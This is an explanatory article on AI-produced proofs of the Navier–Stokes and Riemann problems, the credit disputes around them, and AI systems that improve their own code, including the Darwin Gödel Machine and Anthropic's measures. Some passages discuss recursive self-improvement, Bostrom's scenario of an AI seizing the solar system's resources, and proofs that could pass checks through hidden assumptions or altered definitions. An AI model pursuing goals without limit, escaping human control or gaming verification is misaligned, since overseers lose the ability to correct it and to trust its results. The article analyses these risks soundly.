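People therefore helped guide the search. They noticed which partial result mattered, moved the agents accordingly and spread ideas between groups. Buckmaster, the mathematician at the centre of the credit dispute, says OpenAI first told him that the model had been given only the problem statement, and that he learned the rest during the call. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff supplied the mathematics of the proof, which would have been a much larger contribution than organising the search.

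### Compared with one mathematician, or with a field

OpenAI representatives said at a press conference that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, put OpenAI's own computing cost at several million dollars, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports.

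No single mathematician is a sensible comparison for this. At the usual rate of about three words to four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 740 years to read the agents' output. If a mathematician costs a university roughly $200,000 a year, $15 million would pay for 75 years of work.

Comparing the AI with the whole field is also imperfect. Mathematicians had failed to settle the problem in about 90 years, but most groups were working on the version without a force. The method also came from the field. In his 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa, then Córdoba's student, began to develop a way to build blow-ups without computer simulation. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains on Mathstodon that the method adds small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow. The larger movements amplify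 each correction until it dominates the flow, just in time for the next one. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but it needed a rough force. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work, and the remaining task was to make the force smooth.

A fairer comparison would be with what a few specialists in this method would have achieved with $15 million and several years, but nobody ran that experiment. The closest is the work of Buckmaster and Alpöge, which took about a year, but they used language models throughout, so it doesn't show what people can do unaided.

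The $15 million cost of proving one theorem is a serious objection to the claim that machines are more efficient than mathematicians, but a weak objection to the claim that the system can do mathematics at the highest level. Models from a few years earlier could not have produced this proof at any cost, and thousands of agents guessing blindly would not produce a correct 166-page argument. Money also can't make mathematicians do 75 years of work in four days, because they can't share ideas or check each other's work nearly that fast.

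### The credit dispute

Tristan Buckmaster, who studies fluid equations at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, collaborated without their employers' involvement. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations by extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, and a week later they had checked it in Lean. They meant to spend longer making the proof readable, but published on the night of 7 September because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. OpenAI announced its own result the next morning. Buckmaster apologised for one of the hurried papers, calling it "AI slop".

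He had two complaints about how OpenAI reached its proof. He knew of almost nobody else trying to reach the Clay problem through a smooth force, so he became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI had done so within days of a rumour about his work. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, and he says OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether its model had trained on those sessions. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

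OpenAI agrees that the rumours set off its effort. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as writing, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The company denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It first said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way", including through training.

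The dispute is also about authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's name to be removed from a joint paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms. OpenAI says it offered the pair a simultaneous release that would recognise their priority, and it does recognise it on the forced Euler problem.

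OpenAI's version is plausible. Its staff didn't need a leak to think of a smooth force, because Clay's statement of the problem includes one in options (C) and (D), and the company tried all four options. Its agents also solved the Euler problem without a force, unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge, which would be strange if they had copied the pair's proof. But the pair had that proof almost two weeks before OpenAI began to train the new model, so their drafts could in principle have been in its training data. Only OpenAI has seen the evidence that they were not. An outside auditor could search that data, as one could in the similar dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery.

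The rumour also helped, even if the drafts did not. Mathematicians often give up on a problem because they can't tell whether it is within reach. A report that someone has just solved it gives others a reason to spend millions of dollars on it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had no such report when they worked on the problem.

On 20 November the pair announced a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force, in both unlimited and periodic space. If it is right, it proves (C) and (D) and disproves (A) and (B). The paper is 79 pages long, and *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean version has about 600,000 lines. But the Lean proof assumes that a particular numerical description of the flow exists, and the pair had not released the file that is supposed to establish this. The code therefore shows only that the equations blow up if such a flow exists.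 The unforced problem is still open until other people can check the file.

This proof would also be a joint achievement of people and machines. Buckmaster and Alpöge used Claude throughout, and Buckmaster called the write-up "heavily LLM-assisted". They chose the line of attack as specialists, whereas Bubeck's team directed agents but gave them little expert guidance on the mathematics. OpenAI's effort is therefore better evidence of what a machine can do without much help from specialists, even though its theorem is weaker.

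### A proof that few people can learn from

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter calling the aims of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned", The Straits Times reports in *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes more of the letter, including the claim that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work.

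If the medallists are right, the number of solved problems is only a proxy for what mathematicians value. It used to be a good proxy, because a person who solved a famous problem nearly always understood the solution and could teach it to others. But the Bulgarian report *AI реши задача на 90 години* ("AI solved a 90-year-old problem") describes experts who have learnt little from OpenAI's proof, although they think it is technically correct. James Maynard of Oxford, one of the medallists who signed the letter, found it very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

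In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the letter. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that people have produced proofs that no individual can fully absorb. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages by many authors. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret a machine's proof too, and he doesn't think that is necessarily a fault.

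Nguyen's example shows that an unreadable proof can be a great achievement, but not that the machine understands it. Turing would have tested its understanding by asking questions. An examiner could ask OpenAI's model why the method needs a force, or which step fails if the fluid is thicker, and compare the answers with a specialist's. Good answers would be better evidence of understanding than the proof alone, and would help mathematicians learn from it.

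Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University says in The New Indian Express' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* that AI has not yet made the kind of creative leap that produces new mathematics. That is a fair criticism of the Navier–Stokes proof, which completed a programme that other people had begun. But the standard is high, since most good mathematicians also spend their careers extending other people's methods.

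### Hundreds of papers at once

On 6 October OpenAI published a large collection of results from the same unreleased model. The Next Web counts 722 manuscripts in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports 706 "significant results". The figures probably differ because one result can take more than one manuscript, so 722 is the better measure of the release's size.

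The collection includes a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. The number of correct new theorems may therefore be lower than the total released.

Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians meant. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or interesting. An expert who needed one week per manuscript, which is optimistic for long ones, would take about 14 years to get through all 722. OpenAI saves that time by publishing first and leaving the work to other mathematicians. The Fields medallists had already objected in September that machine-made ideas depend on "willing mathematicians" to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject.

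OpenAI responded to the September criticism by setting up an independent advisory group to help review and share new results. The group has no say in how fast the company pursues them.

### Why the number of attempts matters

One correct proof is enough to show that a system *can* solve a problem of that difficulty, because the proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it. One accepted conference paper is weaker evidence, since a developer that submits many papers may get one accepted by luck.

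Altman's claim that AI is "mostly smarter" than the best scientists depends on how often the system succeeds, which the Navier–Stokes proof isn't enough to show. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried in September. More than half of these went into problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's announcement describes only the Euler result from that work. The agents began with all six open Millennium problems and solved one. The headline mentions only that success, though one in six isn't a fair success rate because OpenAI took agents away from the other five.

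Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, avoided this problem in its FrontierMath Erdős test in September 2026. It gave 68 open problems to GPT-6 Astra, with a fixed budget, and the model solved two. That is a 3% success rate, but with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 10%.

The October release does not include the number of problems attempted. At Astra's success rate, a system would have to attempt about 24,500 problems to solve 722. The unreleased model is stronger, so it may have needed far fewer attempts. At a success rate of 50%, it would have needed about 1,400. Either way, the result would be the same 722 manuscripts, but at Astra's rate the model would fail at nearly every open problem a mathematician gave it.

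Tao complains in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches, even though dead ends in mathematics often lead to later breakthroughs.

Defenders of OpenAI can answer that mathematicians don't publish their failures either. Nobody thinks less of a great mathematician for the problems she tried and abandoned, and most mathematicians would solve none of Epoch's 68 problems in any reasonable time. This is a good reason not to dismiss Astra's two solutions, but a list of open problems also understates what people can do, because it leaves out every problem they have already solved. Humanity's score on such a list is zero by construction, so a machine that solves two of the 68 has outperformed people only on problems chosen because nobody had solved them.

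## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was also an unsolved problem, but people had named it as a test of AI for years before any machine could seriously attempt it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician from the Navier–Stokes credit dispute, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Independent checkers confirmed the proof the next day. It is far less clear how much of the proof was Claude's work, and mathematicians are still trying to understand why the proof works.

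### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They thin out as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below any limit. The hypothesis is about how far wrong that estimate can be. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

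Here s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part and corresponds to a point on a plane. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but a standard technique extends the function to every other point except s = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that these other zeros all lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

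If all the zeros lie on the line, the error in the estimate for the number of primes below x is never much larger than √x times the logarithm of x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is out by at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003%. Computers had already found trillions of zeros on the line, but a proof has to cover every zero. Mathematicians had also proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis, as the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The proof confirmed these results.

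### A test named in advance

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Understanding AI cites this scenario to explain why the problem came to matter so much to people who worry about AI. Bostrom used the example to warn about machines that pursue a harmless goal without limit, not to propose a test of ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, goes further and calls the hypothesis "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as the warning sign.

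Naming a problem in advance matters because a company can otherwise try many problems and advertise the ones it solves. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter thezvi that it had been reasonable to ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, and that this proof is different. But there were failed attempts on this problem too. OpenAI's agents had started on the hypothesis in September before the company moved them to Navier–Stokes. Anthropic also describes a case in which Claude was asked to resolve the hypothesis and couldn't, but found a smaller new result along the way.

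Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. A week before the announcement, the forecast for the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Terence Tao said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and guessed "maybe 2050". Claude put the chance at 0.05% when someone asked about a 40-day window.

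These forecasters were wrong about AI, the problem, or both. Tao had said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If he was right, the proof contains one of these, and Claude probably helped to find it. If he was wrong, the problem was easier than people had thought, much as chess needed less general intelligence than they had expected. Nobody can tell which until mathematicians understand the proof.

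### Six weeks with Claude

Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note on his own website. He had worked on it with Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* ("A brilliant mathematician has done it again"). He had already used Claude in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The timeline in his note starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day of its mass release, so a rival company's model may have supplied part of the starting point.

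That result concerned Stepanov determinants, and the idea Alpöge brought to the problem also goes back to the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov found a simple proof of a similar statement about equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1, in arithmetic that wraps round after a prime number p, as a clock does after 12. The statement is that the number of solutions differs from p by at most a fixed multiple of √p.

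Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero at x = 3 that counts twice, so its multiplicity is 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero of multiplicity 10, there are at most 100 solutions. A well-chosen polynomial gives a limit as tight as the statement requires.

To show that a zero is repeated, mathematicians differentiate the polynomial and check that the derivative is also zero at that point. Nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary primes. Alpöge writes that he and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another, and each lift in the chain takes the place of one repeat.

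Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a weighted count of primes up to X. Alpöge says this suggestion will make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asks what else the length could have been. The multiplicity in Stepanov's argument is also roughly a square root, so the number follows from the analogy. Letting the chain grow without limit seems bolder, because lifts can lead to ever more complicated forms.

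It is less clear who thought of using a chain at all. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge, but in the note he writes only that earlier ideas "led us" to it. He does claim that he chose the general approach, combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that he found the right place to apply them. He writes that Claude then made dozens of contributions as striking as the √X and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

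Alpöge admits he is not an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary, and warns in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the gaps in his knowledge include higher-rank automorphic forms, which are central to the argument. So Claude outpaced a very good number theorist in a subject he knew only partly. A specialist in automorphic forms might have kept up longer.

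The only first-hand account of Claude's role therefore comes from an employee of the company that sells it. The note also appeared the day after Anthropic's stock-market listing, which raised more than $100 billion. Alpöge says the cynical explanation of the timing is wrong. Mathematicians also seldom give away credit for a famous theorem, which supports his account. Independent researchers would need his session records to check his account, and they would need to know which version of Claude he used. The announcement omitted this, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

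### The 250,000 pages

Alpöge wrote in the note that he was releasing only Lean code because a written version would run to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. Newspapers repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that on 23 November he said it was a joke and apologised for the confusion. He finds large numbers very funny and had hoped the absurdly pedantic wording of his main theorem would give the joke away.

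The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and Alpöge concedes that it is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines for readability and one of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The smaller one is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, though its count leaves out comments and blank lines. The length of the first version was a poor guide to how much mathematics the proof needs.

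### Checking 17 million lines

Lean checks the steps of a proof with a small program called the kernel, which can itself have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because two versions are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the intended one. An author could define "zeta function" slightly wrongly, by accident or on purpose, and prove something much easier. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is 1/2. They wrote it well before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted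 it to fit the proof.

Lean will also accept a proof that rests on an extra assumption, even if that assumption is the Riemann hypothesis itself. It can list every assumption behind a theorem, but a person has to read the list. CzechCrunch reports that people had recently found such faults in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs, and Alpöge's own Lean proof for Navier–Stokes also rests on an unconfirmed assumption.

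On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran the proof through Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. They worked from an inert export of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that dozens of people recompiled the code without errors, and that two comparison tools matched its main theorem to the definition in Mathlib.

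Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his own checks. All 175,187 files compiled. The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since checked the 76,000-line version and found no errors.

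The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these to count primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7. The certified result covers this whole family but not the wider families to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that the company Axiom has extended the method to some of those wider families, assuming that three published theorems are correct.

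No other achievement in this debate has been confirmed so strongly so quickly, although the Clay Mathematics Institute's own process for recognising a solution is slower. The proof could be checked without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. If it is wrong, either several separately written programs have all missed the mistake, or there is an error in a definition that specialists had settled beforehand.

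### Masullo's unfinished draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft of about 940 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Masullo had spent nearly 12 years, without using AI, on a proof that covers an even wider family of functions. He had planned to work on it for another year with his former supervisor, Brian Conrad. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* ("He worked on the proof for almost 12 years and planned another year") reports that Conrad's reason for releasing it early was his fear that if they kept quiet, people would conclude that human creativity now requires AI.

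The draft is not yet a proof. On page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models, and that he was taking no position on whether the strategy was correct. McBurnett describes a public project in which about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

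Many of the 293 may be slips that Masullo can easily correct. The single step is much more serious, because proving it would be as hard as proving the hypothesis. Unless he can prove it, his argument is circular.

A finished proof would have allowed a remarkable comparison between one man's 12 or 13 years of work and six weeks of work by Alpöge and Claude. The unfinished draft doesn't show whether a person can prove the hypothesis alone. According to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 Anthropic專家稱憑AI破解 史丹福學者另拋證明*, Masullo acknowledges the draft's many imperfections and argues that they are evidence of human work from start to finish.

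### Credit within the pair

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the bin. He argues that Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. He also rejects the newspapers' framing of humans against machines, and reads Alpöge's note as the record of a collaboration.

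Calegari thinks Alpöge deserves an unusual kind of credit. He borrows an analogy from the mathematician Daniel Litt, based on the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. In this analogy, Alpöge found a book with a proof in it and took it off the shelf. When a reader objected that this made Alpöge sound too passive, Calegari agreed and said he did not know how to judge the achievement.

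The reader had a point, because almost every book in a library of all possible books is nonsense, and finding the right one is nearly all of the work. The analogy also leaves open who found it. Calegari suspects that Alpöge's run of results reflects both skill in using AI and access to better models and more computing power.

Anthropic could try to separate Claude's contribution from Alpöge's by running the same version of Claude, without access to the published proof, first with another number theorist who knows nothing of the method and then with no mathematician. Claude's failure when asked to resolve the hypothesis suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but only if the model was equally strong at the time. Until someone runs such a test, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof remains the better evidence of what AI can do without expert direction.

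### How far the ability extends

Yates thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI "had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He compares it to Move 37, a move by AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that startled expert players. In favour of his view, generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive steps. But people tried less hard than 167 years of failure suggests. IBTimes Australia notes that many experts spent little time on the problem directly because they saw no clear way to attack it. Unlike AlphaGo, Claude also had a partner, who chose the approach.

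It is safer to conclude that an expert working with Claude did something no expert had managed without it. That is still a very large claim about AI, but an AI can be indispensable to a result without being better than the expert at every part of the work.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of making AI better. This interests him more than who deserves the credit. He compares the announcement to news that a private company has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium isn't yet weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

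His argument is strongest for fields where tests are as fast and reliable as in Lean. A program can accept or reject a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a few minutes, so a system can make an enormous number of attempts and learn from each. Testing a new drug takes years and may harm patients, so progress there could be far slower, even if the methods carry over in principle.

*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI's ability hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. An AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof can't be used to choose between this view and the belief that AI is broadly superior to people, because we would expect success in mathematics if either were true. It is strong evidence against a third view, that AI can solve only problems nobody has tried very hard to solve.

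### A theorem nobody can yet explain

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has done much to persuade mathematicians to use Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". James Maynard had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

The complaint is especially strong here because mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades and wanted a proof mainly for the ideas it would contain. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile compared a correct proof that people understood to a Rosetta Stone, because it would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. Certification does not supply that dictionary, but it turns hundreds of conditional results into theorems, which is a real gain even if nobody ever reads the code.

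Before the announcement, Tao had argued that mathematics should reward people less for proving something first and more for explaining, checking and publishing proofs. He made the case in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes. He thinks the most valuable stage is when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". His reason is that proofs used to be scarce but will soon be abundant, and people who can make sense of them will then be in short supply.

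This is a persuasive case for changing how mathematicians earn recognition. It would be a less fair reason to dismiss what Claude did, since people's first proofs of hard theorems are often ugly too. Alpöge himself expects this proof to become much simpler. He thinks real difficulty in a proof is a sign that mathematicians are still using the wrong concepts.

AI is also writing much of the explanation of the proof. Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page account of the original proof, and then a 45-page outline of the shortened one. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page version with Claude, in which he marks the steps he still takes on trust. The 265-page account also has gaps, where nobody has yet turned the code into an argument a person can follow. Tao calls AI's record at this kind of writing "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell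 on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

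## AI systems that write their own code

Yudkowsky's main concern about the Riemann proof was that the same methods could make AI better at building AI. I. J. Good argued in 1966 that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, would lead to an intelligence explosion. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

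Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, but it doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, because each new machine may also be harder to design. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next one is equally hard to design, it takes six months, the one after that takes three, and an endless series of improvements fits into two years. If each successor takes twice as much work as the last, every one takes a year. If the work more than doubles each time, progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

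Good's argument starts with a machine that beats people at every intellectual task, but a weaker machine might be enough. One that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else could still build a successor with wider abilities. Success at self-programming would therefore be only modest evidence that the present machine is broadly superior to people, but a good reason to expect that a later one will be. It could matter more than the other achievements, because a system that fails all the other tests might build one that passes them.

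### Four meanings of self-programming

A company that says its AI writes its own code could mean any of these:

- The AI writes software for the company, such as websites and tools for engineers.
- An agent edits its own harness, the software around the model.
- The AI improves the training of its successor, for example by making the training code faster or finding a better method. Laying out the chips that run the training, as AlphaChip does, also helps.
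- AI systems do all of this without people, including deciding what to try and whether to use the result.

An AI writing its own code is easy to confuse with an AI making itself more capable, but a language model's abilities come mainly from the weights it learned in training, and the code that runs those weights is fairly short. A model could write every line of its maker's software without becoming any more capable. To improve itself in the way I. J. Good had in mind, it would have to improve the process that produces the next set of weights.

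Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving program, the Gödel machine, in 2003. The program would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help it reach its goal. Such proofs are unattainable in practice, because whether a new tool helps an agent depends on the model that uses it and on the task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system makes a change, measures the result and keeps a record of every version that still works.

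The system starts with one agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, it picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its code to make a new agent. The system then tries the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well. It discards any agent that can no longer edit code and adds the rest to the archive, including those that score worse than their parents.

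After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The score was higher, at 38%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, probably in part because the search selected the agent that happened to do best on them.

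The changes were the sort a competent engineer might make. The best agents could view selected lines instead of whole files, and could replace an exact piece of text. They also tried a task several times and had a model pick the best attempt.

Two comparisons help explain why the scores rose. When the original agent made all the changes, rather than letting improved agents modify their successors, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest version, a bad change made later improvements harder. The evolved harness also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search, solving 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks compared with 19% for the original harness. The gains carried over less reliably to other tasks. The agent from the SWE-bench run doubled the original score on Polyglot, but the agent from the Polyglot run only raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 24.5%.

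So improving an agent made it better at improving agents, a very small-scale version of the process Good described. But the underlying model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive never changed, and people chose the tests. Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits what the system can achieve, and they leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

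The results are also modest compared with what human engineers have built. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the first agent simple, so engineers already knew some of the improvements that the search found. The best agent from one SWE-bench run, which took about two weeks, performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had confirmed, but worse than the leading commercial agents.

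Later systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents (2026) can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which adapts its own tools while working on a task. It also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a whole family of agents. This is a sensible change because an agent with a mediocre score can have excellent descendants.

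### What the laboratories count

The companies that train the largest models have gone further, but most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure includes only lines the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines came from automatic tools, not people. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, which the company says is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

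The share of code an AI writes doesn't measure its share of the progress. Compilers, which translate readable code into instructions a processor can execute, have for decades written nearly all the instructions that computers run, but nobody concludes that a compiler is a better programmer than the person using it. Claude does far more than a compiler, since an engineer can give it a vague problem and leave it to find a method, but counting lines of code doesn't capture that difference.

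Code that is easy to produce may also be less valuable. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code that is worth very little. One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard the value is to measure. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but it would be wrong to count them as four years of labour saved, because Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

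Speeding up training code is closer to what Good had in mind. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

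That is a large improvement between models, but Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The human figure reflects only an afternoon or a day of a researcher's work, so it doesn't show the limit of what people can do. Engineers who have spent months on a company's main training code have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies.

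Anthropic has also let agents design their own experiments on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The worst expected result was the weak model's own performance, and the best was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined work, which is about ten times what two people put in during a normal working week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

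Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes a broader measure that Anthropic published in September. Anthropic rated AI's role in its own AI research and development on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and leads or collaborates on more than 90%. It doesn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

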